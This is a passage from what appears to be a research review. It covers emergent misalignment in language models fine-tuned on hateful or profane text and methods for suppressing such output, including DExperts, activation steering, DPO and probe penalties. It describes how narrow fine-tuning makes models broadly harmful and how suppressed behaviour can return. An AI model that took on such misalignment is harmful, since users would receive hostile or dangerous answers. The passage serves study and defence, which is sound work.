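Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain the same behaviour without a general persona. They propose that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that the starting model already represented as similar to the training data. If $h(q)$ is the starting model's activations at the end of prompt $q$, and $\mu$ is the average of these activations over the training prompts, the distance is

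$$d(q) = 1 - \cos\big(h(q), \mu\big).$$

The test used 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully when told to be evil. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that harmfulness fell with every increase in distance. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

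The figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the training data. Insecure code didn't have this confound, and the correlation there was also strong. Distance poorly predicted how harmfulness changed when the team paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it.

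In a more direct experiment on format, they put bad medical advice into the form of code and insecure code into the form of advice, keeping the content the same. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. Askin and Nayak (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, similarly found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same topic.

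Li and colleagues also looked for a misalignment direction common to different organisms. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical organism's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. They don't report the effect of removing a random direction from this organism, so the rise might have come from general disruption to the model.

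### Where the two accounts conflict

Nadaf concludes that different kinds of bad data activate the same persona. Li and colleagues conclude that no direction transfers across all model organisms trained on such data, and that emergent misalignment differs from a switch to an evil persona. Their evidence is better for the claim about directions than for the claim about personas.

The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 in fine-tuned models but only −0.08 in models that a system prompt had told to be evil. With the prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and in Olmo it was as strong as after fine-tuning. The lack of a correlation is therefore not a reliable general sign that no persona is involved.

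The two studies' measurements also conflict less than their conclusions. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between the activation changes in three organisms trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found high similarity among organisms trained on advice or ordinary chat. The exceptions were organisms trained on code, which Nadaf's comparison of organisms left out. Code appears in the persona subspace only because the original model was given code answers after different system prompts.

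Two organisms can also shift in different directions within the same subspace. Suppose two orthogonal directions in this subspace represent recklessness and malice. One organism might shift by (1, 0), becoming more reckless, and another by (0, 1), becoming more malicious. Both shifts lie entirely within the subspace, but their cosine similarity is zero.

Both accounts could be right if the persona subspace affects what kind of harmful answer a model gives, while distance affects how strongly a prompt activates that subspace. A good test would be to fine-tune on insecure code with Nadaf's subspace removed. Researchers could also measure how strongly each of Li and colleagues' 822 prompts activates the subspace. If prompts that activated it equally produced equally harmful answers at any distance, distance would be affecting the answers through the persona subspace.

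For now, the effect of format is probably the safest result to apply to hate organisms, because it comes from changing the training data of several models, whereas Nadaf's interventions were on only one model.

### Losing the difference between characters

Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that a model may partly lose its ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per item. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of answers before fine-tuning on insecure code and in 73% afterward. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent.

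Much of this happened after harmless training too. The copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code gave extreme ratings 48% of the time. Across four model families, the consistency measure fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

A hate organism that gives hostile answers as a nurse, a teacher and a shopkeeper may have a firm disposition toward hostility, or it may only have become bad at playing different people. Repeating the questions would help distinguish the two, since the answers should be stable in the first case and more erratic in the second. The copy trained on harmless text would show how much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

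### Comparing organisms that have learned different amounts

One organism may look more broadly harmful than another only because it has learned its training data better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to allow for this. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a probit transformation:

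$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ is how quickly the behaviour in the other domain rises with the behaviour in the trained one. Each pair of domains had its own line, which was broadly similar across models and training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the behaviour of a model left out of the fit, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

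For a hate organism, the trained rate could be the share of hateful answers about groups, and the other rate could be the share of harmful answers to neutral questions. If $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, an explicit-hate organism with a trained rate of 60% would give harmful answers to about 20% of neutral questions, and an implicit-hate organism with a trained rate of 30% would do so for about 9%. Both organisms are on the same line, so the explicit organism's higher trained rate is enough to explain why it gives harmful answers to neutral questions about twice as often. To show that the kind of hate matters, researchers would have to find that the two kinds produce different lines, or that organisms equally hateful about groups have different rates on neutral questions.

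Training only the last three layers usually made the slope for unsafe behaviour shallower. The slope from medical to DIY advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference. If *Executing Toxicity* is right that abusive tweets mostly change late layers, explicit hate might spread less to neutral prompts than implicit hate does. This is quite speculative, because changes concentrated in late layers may not have the same effect as training only those layers.

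### Swearing, false claims and the missing hate test

There may be experiments that fine-tune a model on a hate corpus and then test it for emergent misalignment, but none has turned up. The closest is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, which tests swearing without hate. Its pseudonymous author, megasilverfist, had a model rewrite factual answers on Wikipedia topics with plenty of profanity. That model and a second one then filtered out answers that were hostile to the reader, insulted cultures or added factual claims. megasilverfist fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the roughly 2,000 answers that remained.

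The resulting model talked like someone who swears a lot. It was often gruff or selfish, and a few answers were harmful, including a request to track down a woman who had left. Of the 75 answers the automated judge rated worst, the author apparently considered ten clearly malicious. The judge gave many harmless answers low scores because of their language, even when instructed to ignore profanity. The same bias would make an explicit-hate organism look more misaligned than it is.

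This experiment is informal and covers one small model, but it suggests a useful control for explicit hate, which is to train a copy of the model on text with the same amount of swearing but no hostility to groups. A follow-up note, *megasilverfist's shortform*, reports at least two separate directions for emergent misalignment but does not yet give the full results. Another informal post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, found emergent misalignment after training on harmless answers that mention excrement. Broad misbehaviour after training on explicit hate could therefore come partly from breaking norms of polite speech.

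Implicit hate may cause misalignment in a different way, because many stereotypes are false factual claims. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on claims that a model treats as false can cause misalignment even when the claims are harmless. A ToxiGen statement might therefore have more effect on a model that strongly associates the opposite claim with a group than on one that already rates the stereotype as likely. If so, the effect of fine-tuning could depend as much on the starting model as on the corpus.

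Individual examples may also have very unequal effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) could strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment by filtering bad advice according to each example's estimated influence. A simple harmfulness score also helped identify the important examples. In a forum archive, a small number of violent posts might affect the model more than thousands of mild insults. The average toxicity of a corpus would then poorly predict its effect on neutral prompts.

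### Predictions for three kinds of training text

Fine-tuning data can present the same hateful content as raw forum threads, single ToxiGen statements or an assistant's answers to users. In the assistant format, for example, the invented post about the till becomes the reply to "What do you think of the new neighbours?" All entries in the table are predictions for an instruct model tested on neutral questions in chat format.

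| Account | Raw forum text | Single ToxiGen statements | Chat-formatted hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace | Moderate spread: posts on many subjects suggest a hostile author, but not that the assistant is the author | Weak to moderate spread: the statements suggest a prejudiced author but cover little else | Strong spread: the assistant itself gives the hateful answers |
| Distance | Most harm on prompts that resemble forum arguments | Most harm on prompts about minorities, little elsewhere | Strongest spread, because the training and test formats match |
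| Persona-model collapse | Some loss of distinct characters, limited by the variety of users | More loss, because the statements have a uniform voice | Most loss, especially if every answer has the same attitude |
| Generalisation line | Compare with the others at equal rates of hate about groups | Same | Same |

Under both the persona account and the distance account, chat-formatted hate should spread furthest, so that result alone wouldn't favour either. A better test would ask one organism trained on chat-formatted hate two sets of harmless questions, one about people and one about a topic such as gardening. Harmful answers should be much rarer for the gardening questions if distance matters most, but fairly common for both sets if the model has adopted a hostile persona.

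The distance account is also harder to apply to raw text, because forum posts and ToxiGen statements don't divide neatly into prompts and answers. Researchers would have to choose which activations define the centre of the training data. They could reasonably average over whole texts, but Li and colleagues' main result used prompts.

The educational control also has a natural counterpart in chat format. One copy of the model would train on hateful posts presented as sincere opinions, and another would train on the same posts presented as examples requested for a moderation test. If only the first copy behaved badly on neutral questions, the hateful words alone couldn't explain it. Raw forum text has no such counterpart, because adding a legitimate purpose would change the text itself.

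### Traces of the training topic on ordinary text

An organism can behave perfectly well on neutral prompts and still reveal what it learned from. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues ran fine-tuned models and their starting models on the same 10,000 web texts. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations:

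$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{start}}_j(x_i)\Big),$$

where $j$ is the position and $x_i$ is one of the $n$ texts. They then converted this average into the tokens it made most likely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance.

Adding the average difference to the model's activations during generation also produced text resembling the training data. An automated investigator given these results but unable to question the model identified the broad training topic for 82% of the organisms. When it could ask the model a few questions, it reached the 91% reported earlier. The trace was still readable when the comparison model was the original base model, so an auditor might not need the exact instruct model that fine-tuning started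 from.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If all the training texts share a feature, a model can lower its loss by representing that feature all the time. Removing the trace improved the models' predictions of ordinary text in two of three cases, which fits this explanation. In the third model, removing almost any direction did some damage, so the test was less informative.

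A simplified calculation shows why ToxiGen might leave a strong trace. Suppose that each training text changes the activations by its own amount $e_i$, and that a share $s$ of the texts also adds a common change $c$. The average is

$$\bar{\delta} = s\,c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i.$$

If the individual changes are unrelated, they largely cancel, and what remains is mostly $s\,c$. Nearly every ToxiGen statement makes a short generalisation about a minority, so $s$ is close to 1 for that element. In a /pol/ archive, people also discuss elections, films and each other, and most posts don't score as toxic. There, $s$ is much lower for hostility to groups, so its trace should be weaker. Real training doesn't just add up separate changes, so the formula explains the prediction but doesn't confirm it.

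Posts on the forum share features such as slang and the way users cite earlier posts, so the forum's trace might be readable and point to an imageboard without pointing to hate. Similarly, if the most likely tokens in the ToxiGen trace were the names of minorities, a copy trained on the benign half could have much the same trace. Subtracting the benign copy's average difference from the toxic copy's would give a better estimate of the hostility.

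Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web texts into the training data. One web text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces substantially, and two for every fine-tuning text brought the steering results close to normal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller amount was enough, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well. A forum archive already contains a lot of unrelated conversation, which should have a similar effect. Szablewski and colleagues' mixed results suggest that researchers should measure the reduction each time.

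Each organism might therefore be hard to detect with the method that suits the other. A toxicity classifier that reads single outputs would probably flag a forum organism's slurs but miss many of a ToxiGen organism's polite generalisations. An auditor who can compare activations with those of the starting model might identify the ToxiGen organism more easily than the forum one. To find out whether implicit hate itself causes this difference, researchers would need an explicit corpus as uniform as ToxiGen, with one short hostile statement per example. Otherwise, the difference could arise because the forum text is more varied.

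## Suppressing hateful output by steering, decoding and retraining

Researchers can try to suppress a model's hateful output by changing how it chooses words, altering its activations while it writes, or retraining it. All three methods need examples of what to suppress. Most published versions used slurs and insults, so they may fail to suppress politely worded stereotypes. Model organisms fine-tuned on explicit or implicit hate would be good subjects for testing this, but nearly all published trials use ordinary models.

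### How DExperts uses a toxic model

One early method uses a toxic text generator as a tool. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on comments from Jigsaw's newer collection. The "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the "expert" from about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked. While a third model writes, the program combines the three models' probabilities for every possible next token $x$:

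$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{anti}}(x)}\right)^{a}.$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ comes from the model generating the text, and $a$ sets the strength. A token becomes less likely if the anti-expert gives it a higher probability than the expert does. Kilcher's proposal to detect toxicity by comparing GPT-4chan with GPT-J uses a similar ratio. The anti-expert is close to an explicit-hate organism, although many toxic Jigsaw comments are insults between strangers.

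Here is an example with invented probabilities and $a = 1.5$:

| Next word | Writing model | Expert | Anti-expert | Multiplier | Result before renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| A word that completes a stereotype | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.716 | 0.036 |

The program then rescales all the results to add up to 1. If the expert and anti-expert divide their remaining probability among the other words in the same proportions as the writing model, the slur ends up at about 0.000017 and the stereotype word at 0.031. This makes the slur more than a thousand times less likely, but the stereotype word only 1.6 times less likely. A stereotype that depends on three such words would become about four times less likely.

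The example assumes that the anti-expert has learned little about stereotypes. Liu and colleagues describe theirs as a model of overt toxicity, but they also expect it to pick up subtler signals. In their toy example, the toxic model continues "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" by giving more weight to "her" than to "his", though neither word is abusive. Researchers would have to measure how much an anti-expert trained on Jigsaw comments has learned about stereotypes.

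Before applying the formula, the program keeps only the writing model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of its probability. The expert can't bring back a discarded token, so if an explicit-hate organism put nearly all its probability on several insults, DExperts could only choose among them.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation, as scored by Perspective API, for 52.0% of the prompts. With DExperts, this fell to 12.8%, but perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. The method also worked on a small version of GPT-3, although the researchers could see only its 100 most likely tokens at each step.

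Human raters saw a smaller difference. When they compared single continuations for 120 prompts, they judged the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse. A smaller difference is partly to be expected, since most single continuations of harmless prompts aren't toxic to begin with.

The expert is useful because it was trained on the same kind of comments as the anti-expert, so their shared features cancel out. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 itself as the expert, 19.1% of prompts had a toxic continuation and perplexity rose to 52.0. They also found that about 650 toxic comments were enough to reduce toxicity about as much as the best earlier method. The Gab Hate Corpus, with about 2,500 hateful posts, might therefore be large enough to train one anti-expert on its explicit posts and another on its implicit ones.

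### A gap between explicit and implicit prompts

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small and $a = 1.5$, and also tested prompts from ToxiGen. An output counted as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5. DExperts raised the share of safe outputs on RealToxicityPrompts from 95.8% to 100%. On ToxiGen, 98.5% of outputs were safe with DExperts. The paper concludes that the method is brittle against implicit hate.

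The biggest problem with this conclusion is that the study doesn't report GPT-2's toxicity rate on ToxiGen without DExperts. If that rate was already 1.5%, DExperts did nothing, but if it was 30%, DExperts removed 95% of the toxic outputs. A high starting rate is plausible, because in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026), four instruct models given ToxiGen prompts produced 34% to 40% toxic outputs by the same judge and cutoff. Those models are newer and far larger than GPT-2 Small, so this is only weak evidence. But DExperts may well have removed more toxic text on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts, where only 4.2% of outputs were toxic without it.

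The ToxiGen outputs could also be longer, up to 30 tokens compared with 20 for RealToxicityPrompts. If every token carried the same small risk of making the text toxic, a failure rate of 1.5% over 30 tokens would be about 1.0% over 20, so length alone could explain a third of the gap. Length probably also explains most of the difference in generation time, which was 2.0 seconds per output on RealToxicityPrompts and 3.2 on ToxiGen. The study attributes this difference to extra work on difficult prompts, but DExperts does the same calculation for every token, so 50% more tokens should take about 3.0 seconds.

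The study also doesn't give the number of outputs in each test. If there were 200 in each and three were toxic overall, all three would come from ToxiGen about one time in eight even if the true rate were the same in both tests. If there were 1,000 in each and 15 were toxic, all from ToxiGen, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts is hard to interpret for the same reason. The 12.8% in the original experiment means that at least 0.5% of single outputs were toxic, and at that rate more than a third of samples of 200 would contain no toxic output.

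Perspective could have made the gap look smaller or larger than it was. If it detected only 30% of the implicit hate and flagged nothing else, the true failure rate on ToxiGen would be 5%. If it instead flagged harmless sentences about minorities, the gap would look too large. The study describes the failures as stereotypes presented as facts, coded language and backhanded compliments. These all scored above 0.5, so they are implicit hate that Perspective can detect. To find the rest, human raters would have to read the outputs it did not flag.

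The 1.5-point gap is therefore weak evidence about implicit hate. The way DExperts works is a better reason to expect a difference. The replication suggests training an anti-expert on ToxiGen. The benign half of ToxiGen would be a natural source for the expert, because GPT-3's style and the names of the groups would then mostly cancel out. If this anti-expert gave the stereotype word in the example a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.05, the word's final probability would fall from 0.05 to about 0.0045 before renormalising. However, a word like "poor" might also become rare in accurate sentences about poverty in that group.

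### Pretraining with 4chan posts

Toxic data can also make a model easier to steer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model trained on very little toxic text does not cleanly separate toxicity from other features, so removing toxicity damages those features too.

They began with a toy experiment. Its training data came from three sources, each of which produced four simple repeating sequences. A tiny transformer had to represent all 12 sequences with only four activations per token, so their directions couldn't all be perpendicular. For a sequence with direction $v_i$ (of length 1), they defined its entanglement as

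$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the strongest overlap with any other direction. An entanglement of 0.8 means that moving the activations one unit along $v_i$ also moves them 0.8 units along some other direction, or against it. If the 12 directions were spread as evenly as possible, the value would be about 0.43.

Li and colleagues then varied how much data one source contributed. When it contributed little, its sequences were more entangled than those from the other sources. As its share grew, the entanglement of its sequences fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. That is still far from a clean separation, but the direction of the change fits the researchers' hypothesis.

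For the main experiment, they pretrained Olmo-1B from scratch on 20.1 billion tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web text, and added posts from the same /pol/ archive that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. They varied the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, with two training runs at each level. They treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but Papasavva and colleagues' Perspective scores suggest that the share of openly toxic text was much smaller.

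To test whether toxicity had become easier to read from the activations, the team trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, using 8,960 ToxiGen statements with human ratings. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without any. The gain was larger among the best heads, the ones that matter for steering. Training on text with plenty of explicit hate seems to have made implicit hate slightly easier to detect inside the model, although /pol/ also contains stereotypes and coded language.

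For a second probe, trained on Jigsaw comments, Li and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the model trained on C4 and 4chan data. The list for the 4chan model includes "Jew" and "Jews". If a group's ordinary name is close to the toxicity direction, steering away from toxicity could also make the model less likely to mention the group.

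They then steered the models during generation by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. These are the results for the models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is Perspective's score on a scale from 0 to 100, and loss is in nats per token on ordinary web text.

| 4chan data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
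|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With weak steering, it was less toxic, and its ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's. It also scored lower than the clean model did with strong steering, and had a much smaller loss. When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

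Strong steering raised the loss of the 10% model by 0.61 nats, which takes perplexity from about 14 to 25. Some of the very low toxicity at that strength could come from worse text, so the results for weak steering are more convincing.

Yu and colleagues found no ToxiGen direction that worked, but Li and colleagues apparently took their steering directions from the ToxiGen probes. If so, directions learned from implicit hate lowered toxicity on both sets of prompts. Li and colleagues may have succeeded because they were steering base models away from toxic output, as Yang and colleagues did with their Jigsaw directions. Li and colleagues also used 30 attention heads instead of one direction for the whole model.

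Retraining gave a similar pattern, with one interesting difference. Li and colleagues trained their models further on general instruction data and, separately, with DPO on general preference data:

| Method | 4chan data | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | None | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Instruction training | 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| DPO | None | 38.9 | 29.7 |
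| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |

After DPO, the model with 4chan data scored 56% lower than the clean one on RealToxicityPrompts but only 29% lower on ToxiGen. With weak steering, it scored 19% lower on RealToxicityPrompts and 55% lower on ToxiGen, possibly because the steering directions came from ToxiGen and so suited its prompts. Results from two older methods, which label each pretraining text with its toxicity, are another reason not to rely on one set of prompts. These methods lowered the ToxiGen score to 22.0 and 19.0 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score at 28.3 and 30.1, close to the untreated model's score.

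The team also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with 10% 4chan data. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. Steering clearly helped, but with 200 prompts the difference between the two steered models could easily be chance.

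The main result has a few limitations. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model because it had the lowest toxicity under steering, which makes its figures slightly optimistic. The models with 4chan data also trained on more text in total. Toxicity was measured only with Perspective, so a steered model that had replaced slurs with insinuation could look detoxified.

The experiment also tested pretraining, not fine-tuning. Olmo-1B was trained on the 4chan posts mixed with at least three times as much ordinary text while it was forming its representations. A hate organism is trained on its corpus last, in concentrated form, starting from a model that already represents most slurs. An explicit-hate organism would plausibly also be easier to steer than its toxicity suggests, but the rise above 10% is a reason to doubt it. There is even less evidence for an implicit-hate organism, because Li and colleagues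 didn't pretrain a model on text like ToxiGen. Fine-tuning the clean Olmo-1B on matched explicit and implicit posts and repeating the steering would test both cases with fairly little compute.

### Retraining on ToxiGen prompts

Zhang, Jiang and Zou approached the problem from the implicit side. Their method, self-reflective detoxification, has an instruct model produce its own training data:

1. The model responds to ToxiGen prompts and picks out the expressions in its responses that it considers toxic. The most frequent ones, usually 50, become its signal list.
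2. It responds to more prompts. Whenever it writes a listed expression, it stops and judges whether the text so far is toxic.
3. If it judges the text toxic, it rewrites it and carries on from the new version.
4. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten text to the original.

The researchers used 20,000 ToxiGen prompts for training and 4,000 others for testing. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox, whose pairs differ mostly in rude words. These are the shares of outputs that Perspective scored as toxic:

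| Model | Before | After ParaDetox | After self-reflective detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% |

This is probably the closest thing to a comparison of explicit and implicit data for retraining. On average, ParaDetox lowered the toxic share by 10 percentage points, and the ToxiGen-based data lowered it by 21. Learning to avoid rude words therefore reduced toxic output on ToxiGen prompts too, but only about half as much. A simple reason is that the preferred sentence in a ParaDetox pair may be polite but still contain a stereotype.

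But the two datasets differ in more than explicitness. The ToxiGen-based pairs came from the same collection as the test prompts, and each model wrote its own pairs, whereas people wrote the ParaDetox rewrites. Zhang and colleagues also used their method to rewrite text from ParaDetox prompts, but they report only the quality of those rewrites. Training a model on those rewrites and testing it on ToxiGen would remove the difference in authorship.

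The main results include no toxicity test on explicit-hate prompts. A model that has learned to avoid subtle hate may not avoid slurs, and the most toxic output from each retrained model still scored at least 90 out of 100.

The method may also miss much of the implicit hate. It doesn't check sentences that contain none of the 50 listed expressions, and it doesn't count a sentence as a failure if Perspective scores it as harmless. A remark like the one about the till could easily pass both tests. The list can include phrases that are offensive only in context, which helps, but choosing expressions by frequency works better for slurs than for stereotypes expressed in many different ways.

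A model organism would be poorly suited to this method because it would have to judge its own output. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished toxic from harmless ToxiGen text almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995), while its base version reached only 0.734. Fine-tuning on hate might damage this ability, so a researcher would do better to use the original instruct model to judge and rewrite the organism's output.

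### A penalty for toxic activations

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tests whether a researcher can train a model on toxic text without making it toxic. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h),$$

where $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is a probe's estimate, from the activations $h$ in layer 20, that the text is toxic.

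Ordinary fine-tuning on the comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. The first increase is useful because it is one of the few published measurements of how much more toxic a generator becomes after training on abusive comments, though the experiment had no copy trained on harmless comments for comparison. The effect of the penalty is too small to trust, because it is a difference of three replies out of 100 from a single training run, and stronger penalties gave anything from 32% to 42% with no clear pattern.

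The shape of the penalty may be part of the problem. If $w$ is the probe's list of weights, the push on the activations is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\lambda p = \lambda\,p(1-p)\,w.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the probe's output $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98 or 0.02. The penalty may therefore have little effect on openly abusive comments, where $p may be close to 1, and on polite stereotypes, where $p$ may be close to 0. The team didn't test implicit hate, and they trained their probes on labels from Detoxify, which is biased towards explicit toxicity. An implicit-hate organism trained with this penalty might turn out the same as one trained without it.

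DPO did better. The starting model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and the least and most toxic replies to each prompt formed a training pair. When Detoxify chose the pairs, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. When probes chose them, it fell to 14% or 15%. Detoxify was also the final judge, which gave the model trained on its choices an advantage. Newly trained probes could still detect toxicity almost as well as before in the models trained on probe scores (AUCs of 0.93 and 0.99), but less well in the model trained on Detoxify scores (0.77). This could matter to an auditor who wants to keep monitoring a model after repairing it.

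However, the team applied DPO to the original Gemma model, not to the copy that had become more toxic. Applying it to that copy would have tested whether DPO can repair a model similar to an explicit-hate organism.

### Removing directions at the last layer

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* removes a set of toxic directions from the last layer's activations while the model generates text. The share removed, $\beta$, is usually about half for Mistral-7B. Average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, measured by Detoxify, fell from 50.4% to 31.4% in Mistral-7B and from 50.9% to 36.2% in GPT-J, the starting model of GPT-4chan. In GPT-2 Medium it barely changed, from 54.3% to 53.9%. The paper attributes this to the limited capacity of small models, but an older editing method, DETOX, reduced toxicity in the same GPT-2 model to 24.5%.

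The way the method finds its directions makes it a poor candidate for implicit hate. For every toxic token $y$ that the model wrote, it calculates which change in the last layer's activations would make $y$ more likely. Ignoring some rescaling, that is

$$g = w_y - \sum_k p(k)\,w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the row of the output matrix for token $k$. The result is the toxic word's own output vector minus an average over the vocabulary. The directions therefore mostly represent particular words. Removing them from an explicit-hate organism could suppress its favourite slurs, but the words in a stereotype are too ordinary and too varied for this to work well. RealToxicityPrompts was the only toxicity test, so nobody can tell from these results whether the method has any effect on implicit hate.

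### Testing the methods on hate organisms

DExperts needs some care when the writing model is itself a hate organism. If a researcher used the organism as its own anti-expert, the formula would become

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{anti}}(x)^{1-a}\,p_{\text{expert}}(x)^{a}.$$

At $a = 1$ the organism's probabilities disappear and only the expert's remain. The hate would be gone, but only because the text came from a different model. The anti-expert should therefore be trained on different posts, and preferably start from a different model.

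A researcher could train one anti-expert on explicit hate and another on implicit hate, try each on both organisms, and have people count the hateful outputs. If the explicit anti-expert reduced slurs but not stereotypes, while the implicit one reduced both, implicit data would be the better choice for a general defence. The same design would work for steering directions and for DPO pairs. Each trial should also include a harmless prompt about the same groups, because a method that stops the model from mentioning a minority would also lower the count of hateful outputs.

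The suppressed hate may also come back. DExperts and steering leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without them, and DPO can leave the toxic neurons nearly intact. Model organisms are well suited to testing this because a researcher can fine-tune the repaired model on a few of the original posts and see how quickly the behaviour returns.

The table includes three interventions from earlier sections. "Ordinary" means that nobody had trained the model on hateful text for the trial.

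| Intervention | Model in the trial | Judge | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, Liu and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Perspective, with human raters for 120 prompts | ToxiGen prompts; hate organisms |
| DExperts, replication | Ordinary GPT-2 Small | Perspective | ToxiGen prompts without DExperts; an anti-expert trained on implicit hate |
| Steering attention heads, Li and colleagues | Olmo-1B pretrained with 0% to 25% 4chan data | Perspective | Pretraining on implicit hate; fine-tuned organisms |
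| Self-reflective detoxification | Four ordinary instruct models | Perspective | Explicit-hate prompts, in the main results; hate organisms |
| Probe penalty | Gemma-3-1B during training on toxic comments | Detoxify | Implicit hate |
| DPO with probe scores | Ordinary Gemma-3-1B | Detoxify | Implicit hate; repair of a model already trained on toxic comments |
| Removing last-layer directions | Four ordinary models, including GPT-J | Detoxify | Implicit hate; GPT-4chan |
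| SAE steering, Goyal and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B | Detoxify | Implicit hate; hate organisms |
| Subtracting a toxic value vector, Lee and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-2 Medium | Perspective | Implicit hate; hate organisms |
| Removing a persona subspace, Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during harmful fine-tuning | Share of misaligned answers | Both kinds of hate |
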